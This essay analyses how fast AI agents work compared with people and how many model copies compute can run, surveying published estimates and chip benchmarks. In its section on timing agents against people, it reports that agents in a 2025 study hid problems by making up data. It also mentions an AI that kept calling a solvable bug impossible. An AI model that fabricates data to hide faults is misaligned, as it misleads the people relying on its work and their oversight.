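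Most of this is reasoning that comes before the answer. On average, Fable 5.2 takes almost four minutes to produce the first token of its answer. At 103 tokens a second, it can write about 24,000 tokens in that time, equivalent to 47 minutes of thought at the human rate. A colleague who knows the answer would still reply sooner.

A new version of a model can generate tokens faster but take longer to finish a task because it reasons more. Fable 5.2 used two and a half times as many tokens on the index as Fable 5.1, which used 110 million according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* page. Its token speed rose by only two thirds, so the average task took about 50% longer. This comparison is approximate because the index changed slightly between the two measurements, as did the method of measuring speed. However, GPT-6 Astra's token count barely moved when the index changed, which suggests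 that most of the increase in Fable's token use is real.

Users can usually choose how long a model reasons. Artificial Analysis' *Google* page shows how much difference this makes for Gemini 4 Neon, the highest-scoring of Google's Gemini 4 models:

| Reasoning setting | Minutes per task | Intelligence Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.8 | 44 |
| Medium | 9.1 | 55 |
| High | 15.1 | 60 |
| Extra high | 23.6 | 61 |

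The last step adds more than eight minutes and raises the score by one point. Gemini 4 Carbon, a sister model, takes 33 minutes at its high setting to score 60. Speed also depends on the service used. Gemini 4 Argon gets the same score through Google's AI Studio and its Vertex cloud service, but takes 24 minutes on the first and 34 on the second.

OpenAI has shortened tasks mainly by getting its models to write less. GPT-6 Astra's token speed is close to GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it took less time per task in a simulation of computer work such as filling in forms. Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task and Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports tokens per task rather than tokens per second. Apart from Fable 5.2, only OpenAI's models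 reach the best available scores for the number of tokens they use. Averages can obscure wasted work, though. Keverenge reports that early testers saw GPT-6.2 get stuck in unproductive loops and stop before finishing tasks.

### Waiting for everything else

Artificial Analysis calculates its minutes per task by dividing the number of tokens a model generates by its speed, which leaves out the time that tools take to run. An agent, meaning a model that carries out a task over many steps, may have to wait for a program to compile, a web page to load or a test to finish, and generating tokens faster doesn't shorten those waits.

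A test by Cerebras gives an idea of how much this matters. On 31 July 2026 the company ran GPT-5.6 Sol in standard and Ultrafast mode on GDPval, a benchmark of economically valuable office work. Er reports that Ultrafast finished 5.6 times sooner with no loss of quality. If token generation was 14 times faster, the share of the original time that went on generating tokens follows from a standard formula known as Amdahl's law:

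overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share for other things + share for tokens ÷ 14)

An overall speed-up of 5.6 means that generating tokens took up about 88% of the original time. In a task that used to take an hour, the model would have spent 53 minutes writing and 7 minutes waiting for other things. Ultrafast cuts the writing to just under 4 minutes and leaves the waiting unchanged, so the task now takes a little under 11 minutes, about two thirds of which is waiting.

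Further increases in chip speed would help much less. Another fourteenfold increase in token speed would raise the overall gain only from 5.6 to about 8.3, and infinitely fast tokens would raise it to 8.7. These limits are rough because the fourteenfold figure is OpenAI's maximum, and Cerebras doesn't give the token speed during its test. If the actual increase was tenfold, token generation took 91% of the original time and the limit is about 11. Cerebras also has an interest in showing that speed matters.

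The share of time spent waiting varies a great deal between kinds of work. Nakamura describes how Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, used AI to track down a fault in a graphics driver. The fix changed one line, but finding it took 24 rounds of added debugging code and 18 restarts of the system. If each restart and test took five minutes, that would be an hour and a half of waiting, however fast the model generated tokens. Torvalds also had to keep the search going when the AI concluded, several times, that the problem was impossible to solve, and a faster model would not have removed that need.

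OpenAI's researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning. The company expects Ultrafast to let them run several batches in a working day. This seems plausible when the model's own analysis and programming take up most of the night, but Ultrafast won't shorten an experiment that itself takes ten hours to run.

### Agents timed against people

Wang, Shao and colleagues timed people and agents on the same tasks in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), which avoids having to convert thought into tokens. The tasks covered data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents finished in about 12% of the time that people took, making them roughly eight times as fast, and cost at least 90% less. They wrote code for nearly everything, including design work that people did by hand in ordinary applications.

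However, the agents produced worse results than the people and sometimes hid problems by making up data. They therefore saved some of their time by skipping work that a careful person would have done. Checking also reduces the advantage. If a person needs eight hours for a report and an agent needs one, the agent is eight times as fast. But if somebody then spends two hours checking and correcting the agent's version, the report takes three hours, and the advantage falls to less than threefold. The agents in the study date from 2025, and newer models make fewer mistakes, so corrections should now take less time.

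The speed advantage can disappear on tasks that need a lot of reasoning. GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens for an hour-long software task. Writing them all one after another would take between half an hour and five hours at 54 tokens a second, or between 2 and 22 minutes at 750 tokens a second. The real times would be shorter if the model only had to read some of the tokens, and longer if it had to wait for tools.

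## How many copies a training run can supply

After training a model, a developer can use the same machines to run it, typically as hundreds of thousands of copies at about human speed. Most published estimates of how many AI workers there could be start from some version of this calculation, but they range from a few thousand to several billion.

### Three tokens out for every token in

Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. Training starts with the same calculation to get a prediction, then works backwards through the model to find how much each parameter contributed to the error. This backward step takes about twice as much arithmetic as the prediction, so training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, three times as many as running the model.

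So if a developer trains a model on D tokens in T seconds, the same machines could write about 3D tokens in the next T seconds. Dividing by the speed of each copy, r tokens a second, gives the number of copies that can run at once:

copies = 3D ÷ (T × r)

Suppose training uses 15 trillion tokens and takes 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The same machines can generate 45 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or 5.2 million a second. That is enough for about 520,000 copies running at 10 tokens a second, slightly above the human rate of 8.4, or about 51,000 copies running at Claude Fable 5.2's speed of 103 tokens a second.

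The model's size cancels out of the formula because a model ten times larger takes ten times as much arithmetic to run, but also ten times as many chips to train in 100 days. The count is high because models learn from far more text than anyone could read. At 238 words a minute, a person would need about 90,000 years without sleep to read 15 trillion tokens. To finish in 100 days, the chips must process text as fast as about 330,000 people could read it.

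### What raises and lowers the count

More training data raises the number of copies only if the developer also adds chips. Processing twice as much text in the same 100 days takes twice as many machines, which can then run twice as many copies. If the developer instead trains for 200 days on the same machines, the number stays at 520,000.

Developers usually use a larger compute budget to train a larger model on more text. Under the Chinchilla scaling rule, published in 2022, the best ratio is about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so model size and text both grow with the square root of the training compute. A hundred times as much compute therefore trains a model ten times larger on ten times as much text, and supplies ten times as many copies. Developers can also train a smaller model on more text than the rule recommends. Halving the parameters and doubling the text takes the same training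 compute but doubles the number of copies, with some loss of ability.

Sparse designs such as mixture-of-experts don't change the count for a given amount of text, because they save computation in training and inference alike. But it's easy to get too low a count by including every parameter instead of only the active ones. A 2024 project for an AI safety course run by BlueDot Impact calculated how many copies of GPT-4 could run, based on an estimate of the computing power OpenAI had used to train it. The result was 52,000 copies with all of the model's supposed 1.76 trillion parameters active, and 518,000 with only a tenth of them active.

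Chips are also usually less efficient in inference than in training, because they spend much of the time waiting for data from memory, and the formula doesn't account for this. Epoch AI assumes that inference uses between 5% and 30% of the chips' rated arithmetic speed. If training uses 40% and inference only 10%, the number of copies falls from 520,000 to 130,000. Developers can recover some of that loss by storing numbers with fewer bits during inference, which lets the same chip do more operations per second.

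Memory also limits the number of copies, because each copy has to store its own context. Epoch AI calculated that 8,500 tokens of context in Kimi K2.6 take up 0.28 GB. At that size, the contexts of 520,000 copies would fill the memory of about 1,800 H100 chips, leaving no room for the model's weights. With 100,000 tokens per copy, they would fill more than 21,000 chips. An operator short of memory could run fewer copies at a higher speed and still get much of the same total output.

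Copies also have to read, and reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one. A copy that reads nine new tokens for each one it writes therefore needs about ten times as much arithmetic as it would for writing alone.

Reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed, increases the number of copies a training run can supply. *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (Steinhardt, 2023) works through a related case in which a model writes 32 solutions to each problem and trains on five of them. For each token it learns from, the model writes 6.4 tokens, and the backward calculation takes as much compute as writing another two. The total is equivalent to writing 8.4 tokens, compared with three in ordinary training, so each token of this kind of data implies 2.8 times as many copies. A developer that uses reinforcement learning heavily is already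 running many copies of the model during training.

These changes affect the example as follows:

| Change to the example | Copies at 10 tokens a second |
|---|---|
| None | 520,000 |
| Twice the text in the same 100 days | 1.04 million |
| Twice the text in 200 days | 520,000 |
| Sparse model, same text | 520,000 |
| Chips a quarter as efficient in inference as in training | 130,000 |
| Reinforcement learning doubles the training arithmetic, still within 100 days | 1.04 million |
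| Nine tokens read for each token written | 52,000 |

### Estimates from 2022 to 2025

An influential early estimate, in Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), is based on computing operations rather than tokens. Karnofsky imagined an AI, arriving around 2036, that could do any intellectual work a person can do remotely. He took his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which uses the brain to estimate how much computing power such an AI would need. Training would take 10³⁰ operations, and running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Equivalently, it could run several hundred million copies for a year each.

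The copies formula shows why Karnofsky's number is so large. If each copy writes 10 tokens a second, his AI has about 5 trillion active parameters and trains on 33 quadrillion tokens, roughly 2,200 times the 15 trillion in the example. He also assumed that running each copy takes a tenth of the compute in the report's central estimate. With the central estimate, the same training run would supply about 30 million copies.

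Steinhardt started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The computing power used to train it could have run it for 900 billion tokens, equivalent to 3,400 years of nonstop human thought at 380 words a minute. He expected the largest training run in 2030 to be about 33,000 times bigger. By the square-root rule, that multiplies the years of thought by about 180, and he multiplied by another four because GPT-3 had been too large for the amount of text it was trained on. This gave 2.5 million years, which he lowered to 1.8 million because developers might run short of text. The middle half of his forecast ran from 400,000 to 10 million years.

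Steinhardt also thought an operator could make every copy 25 times faster by giving up four fifths of the total output. Shan and colleagues' measurements on Nvidia chips suggest a much worse tradeoff between speed and total output.

Finnveden (2023), in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, estimated a lower limit on the number of copies. He estimated that the world's AI chips could perform 4 × 10²¹ operations a second and assumed that a quarter of them would be available. Under the Chinchilla rule, the largest model they could train in a year would have about 11 trillion parameters. The same chips could then generate 23 million tokens a second, enough for about 500,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each. A smaller model would need less computation per token, so those chips could generate more tokens, and a larger one would need more chips to train. Finnveden used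 this estimate to argue that AI would be numerous before it was better than experts.

In the Future of Life Institute's interview *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy* (2023), Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated that OpenAI could run 300,000 copies of GPT-4 on the chips that had trained it. He assumed 115 days of training, 500 billion parameters and, by the Chinchilla rule, about 10 trillion tokens of text. With those figures and 10 tokens a second per copy, the formula also gives 300,000. He expected parameters and data each to grow tenfold with every new generation, which would mean 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6.

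GPT-5 doesn't seem to have followed that pattern. Epoch AI guesses that it has fewer active parameters than Davidson assumed even for GPT-4. Models got better without needing much more compute to run, so Davidson's method probably underestimated how many copies a given stock of chips could support.

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner assumed that the cost per token would stay roughly flat as models improved, noting that OpenAI charged less for GPT-4 than it had for GPT-3 at launch. He predicted that the first human-level systems would supply perhaps 100 million human-equivalents and would soon run at more than ten times human speed.

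In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that by about 2027 the machines used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. One million instances at those speeds would be equivalent to 10 million to 100 million people working at normal speed. He explained where the speed came from but gave little calculation for the number of instances. He repeats the claim in *The Adolescence of Technology* and adds that the physical world or other software may slow the copies down.

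The BlueDot project tried five methods of answering the same question, and their answers for an AI that arrives in 2030 range from 7,800 copies to about 6 billion. The lowest answer comes from assuming that training always takes 900 billion times as much computing power as one token of inference, as it did for GPT-3. In the copies formula, this fixes the training data at 300 billion tokens, a fiftieth of the example's 15 trillion. The highest comes from assuming that a model trained with 9,000 times GPT-4's computing power would need no more computing power per token than GPT-4.

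Two other methods gave results between those extremes. Dividing the computing power by a brain's 10¹⁵ operations a second gives 22 million copies, and estimating what a future company's chips could produce gives 20 million to 750 million. The fifth method divides any of these estimates by ten or more, to allow for the possibility that the AI needs more tokens than a person to do the same work.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. In the scenario's compute forecast, Dean expects a leading company to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027, each thinking at 50 times human speed. The copies would use only 6% of the company's computing power, mostly on chips designed for inference. The forecast depends on large efficiency gains during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later clarified that, when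 they published, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for such systems, but their median forecasts were somewhat later.

### Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many humans GPT-5 was equivalent to. This estimate relies less on forecasts because GPT-5 was already in use. Epoch first used two methods to estimate how many tokens the model was producing each day.

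One estimate of daily token output starts from the number of chips. Press reports suggested that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100s, with 44% of it, or 480,000 H100s, running models for users. At the H100's rated speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, those chips could perform about 8 × 10²⁵ operations a day if they never had to wait. Allowing for waiting, Epoch estimated about 10²⁵. GPT-5 probably needs 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token, so that is enough for 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

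The other estimate starts from usage. People sent ChatGPT 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, 5.8 times as many as a year earlier, so Epoch projected 4 billion a day by September. At an average of 4,000 tokens per message, that comes to 16 trillion tokens a day. Adding a quarter for developers who use the model through their own software brings the total to 20 trillion.

Combining the two gives a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google reported about 35 trillion a day across all its AI models in July 2025, so the figure is at least plausible. Epoch then converted tokens to workers in two ways, using the human thinking rate and METR's software tasks. Blending the results gave 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

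The interval is wide partly because the assumed chip efficiency and the cost per token each vary by a factor of six. The message count is better grounded, but the length of 4,000 tokens is an assumption, and halving it would halve the total. The two methods also measure slightly different things, since the chip estimate measures how much OpenAI could produce and the message estimate measures how much people asked for.

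Under the older brain-based method, the same chips would supply about 116,000 workers. Epoch describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only about 60 times larger than 116,000.

Seven million workers would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer but only a tiny part of the world's workforce. They would also far outnumber the staff of the leading AI companies, which Epoch estimates at around 10,000 in total, including non-researchers.

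### Estimates from 2026

More recent estimates mostly cover the whole world's chips. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a personal blog post from March, estimates 6.8 million "digital employees", each producing 57.6 million tokens a month, or 100 tokens a second over a 40-hour week. One of its three methods calculates how many such employees could be paid for with the roughly $90 billion a year that the large AI providers earn. This measures how much AI labour customers buy at current prices, which may be less than the chips could supply.

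This is close to the result in Milkweed's *Compute as People*, which uses older data and a simpler calculation. Milkweed estimates that one H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour, for tasks the models can already do. At the end of 2024, the world had Nvidia chips equivalent to about 4 million H100s, which could do the work of about 8 million people if none were used for training.

The newest estimate is much higher. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) projected how much high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip, manufacturers will ship from 2025 to 2027. They chose this memory because its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They then calculated how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips it could supply and how many agents those chips could serve. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the result is 33 million to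 171 million agents running a leading model at the same time. With efficient open models, it would be billions.

An agent can run 168 hours a week, while a full-time worker works about 40. If the chips were always busy, 33 million to 171 million agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 720 million full-time workers. This comparison doesn't account for how much an agent would get done in an hour. Li and Bye also warn that data-centre construction could delay the hardware, so some of it may not be running by the end of 2027.

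| Estimate | Date | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | 2022 | 10³⁰ operations to train, 10¹⁴ a second to run | several hundred million copies for a year |
| Steinhardt | 2023 | training run of 10²⁸ operations in 2030; 380 words a minute | 1.8 million years of work (0.4 to 10 million) |
| Finnveden | 2023 | a quarter of the world's AI chips; Chinchilla rule | 500,000 copies at 50 tokens a second |
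| Davidson | 2023 | GPT-4's training chips; 10 tokens a second | 300,000, rising tenfold per generation |
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | flat cost per token; 100 tokens a minute per person | perhaps 100 million human-equivalents |
| Amodei | 2024 | training machines of about 2027 | millions, at 10 to 100 times human speed |
| BlueDot project | 2024 | human-level AI in 2030; before adjusting for tokens per task | 7,800 to 6 billion |
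| Dean, for *AI 2027* | 2025 | 6% of one company's computing power, end of 2027 | 1 million copies at 50 times human speed |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | OpenAI's inference chips running GPT-5 | 7 million workers (0.4 to 300 million) |
| 01.me | March 2026 | whole world; 100 tokens a second per worker | 6.8 million workers |
| Li and Bye | October 2026 | memory shipped worldwide from 2025 to 2027 | 33 to 171 million agents at once |

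### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how each author converts computing power into people. The brain method assumes that a person's thinking takes about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At the human rate of 8.4 tokens a second, GPT-5 needs about 1 to 5 trillion operations a second, which is 200 to 1,200 times less. The token method therefore gives far larger populations, but it assumes that a token from the model is as useful as a token of human thought. The brain method could be more accurate if AI that can do all of a person's job needs a much bigger model than GPT-5, or many more tokens.

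Even among people who count tokens, there is no agreement on how many make up an hour of human work. Steinhardt's source for the 380 words a minute measured thought in clipped fragments. When the fragments are spelled out as full sentences, the same source gives about 4,200 words a minute, eleven times as many. The choice has a huge effect on the number of workers that GPT-5's 19 trillion tokens a day represent:

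| What counts as an hour of human work | Tokens | Workers, at eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Inner monologue (Aschenbrenner) | 6,000 | 400 million |
| Thinking in fragments (Epoch AI) | 30,000 | 80 million |
| Thinking in full sentences (Steinhardt's source) | 336,000 | 7 million |
| A digital employee (01.me) | 360,000 | 6.6 million |
| GPT-5 on METR's software tasks (Epoch AI) | 100,000 to 1 million | 2.4 to 24 million |

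Aschenbrenner's figure of 100 million human-equivalents is much larger than Epoch's 7 million workers. At 100 tokens a minute each, however, 100 million human-equivalents would produce about 167 million tokens a second, less than the 220 million a second that Epoch estimates for GPT-5 in 2025. By Aschenbrenner's measure, OpenAI already had 100 million human-equivalents that year, although GPT-5 couldn't do most human jobs.

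The METR figures are the best of these for counting useful work, because they record how many tokens a model used to complete a task that people had also done. But they cover only software.

The estimates also cover different sets of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. An estimate for the whole world should therefore be three to five times as high as one for those three companies combined, and the gap should be larger still with an estimate for OpenAI alone.

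The relevant stock of chips depends on what the developer could do once it had a human-level model. Karnofsky argues that the copies could earn money to buy more hardware, which would soon raise their number into the billions. This seems right if the copies can do well-paid remote work, since their owner could outbid most other customers for rented chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* calls it odd to assume even that millions of AI researchers would run on the cluster that trained them. Cloud companies buy most of their AI chips to serve customers. A developer that wants an even better model also needs its cluster for experiments and the next training run, which is why Dean gives the copies only 6% of it.

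### Train once, deploy many

A developer with more chips can also use some of them to train a better model, which improves every copy. Epoch AI argues that this gives AI increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling the computing power more than doubles the output. Human labour has no direct equivalent, because a hospital that improves one surgeon with another year of training can't copy that surgeon.

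The argument needs two assumptions. The first is that twice as many copies of a model do twice as much work. The second is that developers can exchange training for inference while getting the same results. Training a small model for longer, or training it on the answers of a larger one, costs more at the start and makes each task cheaper. Letting a model make many attempts and keeping the best one does the opposite. Together the assumptions give:

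output ∝ inference compute × (training compute)ᶜ

The exponent c measures how much extra training compute reduces the inference compute needed for each task. If c is 1, doubling training compute halves inference compute per task. Epoch's earlier research suggests that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty.

Suppose a company uses 10²⁶ operations for training and the same number for inference. If it doubles only inference, output doubles. If it doubles training as well, each task also needs half as many operations, so output quadruples. With c at 0.5, output would rise by a factor of 2.8 instead. Counting only copies would understate this gain, because each copy also does more work with the same computing power.

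Epoch also considers what would happen if AIs could make computer chips themselves. In its simplified economy, a fixed share of the chips trains better models, the rest make more chips, and nothing wears out. As training accumulates, the growth rate rises, so each doubling of the number of chips takes less time than the last. When c is 1, doubling the accumulated training doubles the growth rate.

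Developers can usually exchange training for inference over only a few orders of magnitude. Epoch shows that this limit matters less when a developer increases both together, because the ratio between them stays within that range. But each task needs some minimum amount of arithmetic, and beyond some point more training no longer makes a model better at the task. Prices also fall as output grows, so four times the output may not earn four times the money. The assumption that twice as many copies do twice as much work looks weakest for tasks that are hard to divide, such as writing a long proof.

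## How quickly the number of deployable copies is growing

The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026. The number of copies at a fixed level of ability can grow much faster than that, because developers keep finding ways to run equally capable models with less compute. The number of copies of the best current model grows more slowly, because the newest flagship models tend to need more compute to run.

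### What the world's Blackwell chips could write

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated the output of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200 and GB300. Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million of them by the end of 2025, and they made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch applied its timing model to all 48,000 racks of these chips, assuming that each ran Kimi K2.6 and gave every user at least 35 tokens a second. That speed is four times the human rate and about what OpenAI's and Moonshot's standard services delivered at the time.

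The result depends heavily on how much text the model has to read before it writes. Each request in this table produces 1,000 tokens, and dividing total output by 35 gives the number of copies that could write nonstop:

| Tokens read per request | Tokens written a second, end of 2025 | Copies at 35 tokens a second | Copies a year later, at 3.4-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 1.9 billion |
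| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 580 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 49 million |

Making the input 16 times longer cuts the number of copies by a factor of 40, because the model relates each token to all the earlier ones and this work grows with the square of the length. Epoch also assumes that the chips read the whole text from scratch for every request. But a coding agent mostly sends back the same history at each turn, and an operator that has stored the intermediate results can skip rereading it. The estimate of 14 million is therefore probably too low for agents with long histories.

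Epoch found that the chips' total arithmetic speed was growing 3.4-fold a year and their total memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. In the long run, the slower of the two limits how fast the number of copies can grow, which gives a growth rate of 3.4-fold a year. This rate assumes that the model and the length of text stay the same.

### Why agent capacity grew faster than computing power

Epoch's November figure of 4.6-fold comes from chip sales and a new measure, the Inference Performance Index. Analysts usually add up chips by their arithmetic speed, which is a poor guide to the performance of a chip that spends most of its time waiting for data. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) explains that the index also accounts for memory and communication between chips. The index counts chips in GB300 equivalents, so a chip that scores a third as well as a GB300 counts as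 a third of one.

The world's computing power, measured by 8-bit arithmetic alone, grew only 2.6-fold over the same year, so each unit of computing power could handle about 77% more agent work than a year earlier. Extra memory can produce this kind of gain. SemiAnalysis compared two Blackwell racks running DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, and found that the GB300 produced up to 2.83 times as much output as the GB200. The GB300 has 50% more memory, and Epoch lists its arithmetic speed as 50% higher too. The model's weights take up the same space on either chip, so all the extra memory is free for users' contexts.

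The figure of 4.6 covers a single year in which Blackwell chips were replacing much weaker ones, so it may not reflect a lasting trend. Growth in computing power looks steadier. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months.

### Counting agents per megawatt

Artificial Analysis has measured the difference between chip generations more directly with its AA-AgentPerf benchmark, launched in June 2026. The benchmark replays recorded sessions in which coding agents fixed problems in public software. Sessions run up to 200 turns, and requests average about 27,000 input tokens. After every tool call, the simulated agent pauses, typically for about a second, as a real agent would while waiting for a program to run.

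The test doubles the number of agents until the system misses a target, then narrows down the largest number it can sustain. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) sets three tiers of service for DeepSeek V4 Pro:

| Tier | Minimum speed, met by three quarters of requests | Longest wait for the first token, met by 95% of requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 tokens a second | 10 seconds |
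| 2 | 60 tokens a second | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 180 tokens a second | 3 seconds |

Artificial Analysis calculates agents per megawatt by dividing the number of agents by the power that the AI chips and their memory draw. This leaves out cooling, networking and ordinary processors, so the figure for a whole data centre would be lower.

Artificial Analysis calls the move from Hopper chips to the next generation, Blackwell, a step change. Nvidia reports launch results of 61,400 agents per megawatt for a Blackwell GB300 rack and 2,600 for the H200, a late Hopper chip. That is about 16 watts per agent on the GB300 and 385 on the H200. Each chip runs 57.5 agents on the GB300 and 1.4 on the H200.

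Nvidia labels these results as being for 30 tokens a second, which isn't one of Artificial Analysis's published tiers. *NVIDIA AgentPerf and the Battle to Define the Agent Infrastructure Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026) gives 91,507 agents per megawatt for the same rack at tier 1, where the minimum speed is 20 tokens a second. Multiplying agents by minimum speed gives about 1.8 million tokens a second per megawatt in both cases, as we would expect if the same output were divided among fewer agents at the higher speed.

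Part of the 24-fold gap between the generations comes from software tuning. Nvidia submitted its own configurations for the Blackwell systems, while Artificial Analysis built the H200 configuration itself. It warned that the H200 and AMD's MI355X might have more room to improve for that reason.

The results also give a rough check on Epoch's estimate. With 57.5 agents per chip, each generating 30 tokens a second, a rack of 72 GB300s produces about 124,000 tokens a second. Epoch's figure for requests of 25,000 tokens works out at 125,000 per rack. The estimate seems about right, though such close agreement must be partly luck, since the models differ and the simulated agents spend some time waiting for tools.

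By November Artificial Analysis had dropped the fixed tiers. Its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* now describes a curve for each system, showing total throughput at every speed, per megawatt, per chip and per dollar of rental. A single figure for the number of agents can mislead. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports two results for Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. The system gave each user 161 tokens a second when handling five requests at a time, and 32 when handling 1,536. Total output was 61 times higher with 1,536 requests, but one request in ten took more than nine seconds to return its first token.

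Vera Rubin should raise the number of deployable copies again, but by an uncertain amount. In August, Nvidia's own tests showed Vera Rubin delivering up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on agent work (Koparkar, 2026, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*). Three months later, Nvidia reported a gain of more than tenfold on MLPerf, an industry benchmark (Koparkar, 2026, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*). The lower figure seems safer for planning, because "up to" describes the most favourable operating point.

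### More copies of what, exactly?

All these growth rates assume the model stays the same. In practice, models change every few months, so copies can be counted in two different ways. The fixed-quality count is how many copies with a given level of ability can run, whichever model they use. The frontier count is how many copies of the best current model can run.

Li and Bye estimate that the same hardware could run 33 million to 171 million agents on a leading model, or about 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is 11 to 58 times as many. Running nonstop, the cheaper agents would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, treats the 1.9 billion figure as an upper bound.

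The counts also grow at different rates. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster than that average, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop. An Epoch AI summary from mid-2026 gives a range of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score.

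It is tempting to multiply 13 by the 4.6-fold growth in capacity, but that would count better chips twice, since they also make each answer cheaper. Dividing money by cost avoids the problem:

copies = spending on running models ÷ cost of running one copy

According to Epoch's *Data Insights*, spending on computing is growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If the share spent on running models stays constant, a 13-fold annual fall in cost would let OpenAI run about 39 times as many copies of fixed quality each year, and Anthropic about 52 times as many.

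Other evidence suggests a much slower fall in cost. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and adjusted them for quality using benchmark scores. The adjusted price fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data shifts the result by 0.49 log points, so the estimate is shaky. Most of the gap between Zhu's and Epoch's estimates probably comes from what they track. Epoch follows the cost of reaching a particular score, which drops whenever somebody releases a cheaper model that can reach it, while Zhu's index covers the whole market, including models that are poor value. Epoch's approach is more relevant to counting how many copies a careful operator could run.

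For the frontier count, the price of the best model is a rough guide to what a copy costs. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $30 per million output tokens, and in November GPT-6.2 Astra cost $40. If that rise continued for a full year, the price would go up 1.6-fold. The possibilities compare as follows:

| Count | Yearly change in cost | Yearly growth in copies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed quality, Epoch's estimate | falls 13-fold | 39 to 52 times |
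| Fixed quality, Zhu's index | falls 2.1-fold | 6 to 8 times |
| Best model, if its price stays flat | none | 3 to 4 times |
| Best model, if its price keeps rising | rises 1.6-fold | 1.8 to 2.4 times |

The rows aren't fully comparable, because Epoch measures the cost of answering a question and the others give prices for tokens. Two list prices are also weak evidence for a trend, and they include the seller's margin, which Epoch guesses is about half the price for OpenAI. Even so, the number of copies of the best model would have to grow several times faster than these list prices imply to match Epoch's fixed-quality rate.

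Epoch estimated OpenAI's fleet at 7 million GPT-5 workers in October 2025. With spending up threefold, the same share of the budget could have supplied between about 44 million and 270 million workers of the same quality a year later, depending on whether Zhu's or Epoch's rate applied. OpenAI instead used much of the money to offer better models.

Those models also do more work before they finish a task. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a conference talk, lists larger models, longer reasoning and the 20 to 100 turns an agent may take as the main causes of rising costs. When a task takes more tokens, each copy finishes fewer tasks, but the number of copies that can run falls only because longer contexts need more memory. Zhu finds that the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models raised token use faster than token prices fell.

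### Whether demand is outrunning supply

The number of tokens Google processes has been growing about tenfold a year, and so has the total for all providers, which the research firm Exponential View put at 40 quadrillion a quarter. Epoch notes that this is around 5 billion tokens a second, including those that models read. If one token in nine is output, models were writing about 560 million a second, which the world's Blackwell chips could easily have managed with short requests.

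Programmers may soon want many more tokens. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, including roughly a million output tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend $300 a day, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. About 14 million software engineers worldwide use AI daily. They would need about 200 million output tokens a second if they all used as many as Meta's average employee, and about 4 billion if they each spent $300 a day.

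With demand growing tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply almost triples each year. If requests average 25,000 tokens, supply starts at 6 billion tokens a second. Demand would catch up in under five months if it started at 4 billion tokens a second, and in about three years if it started at 200 million.

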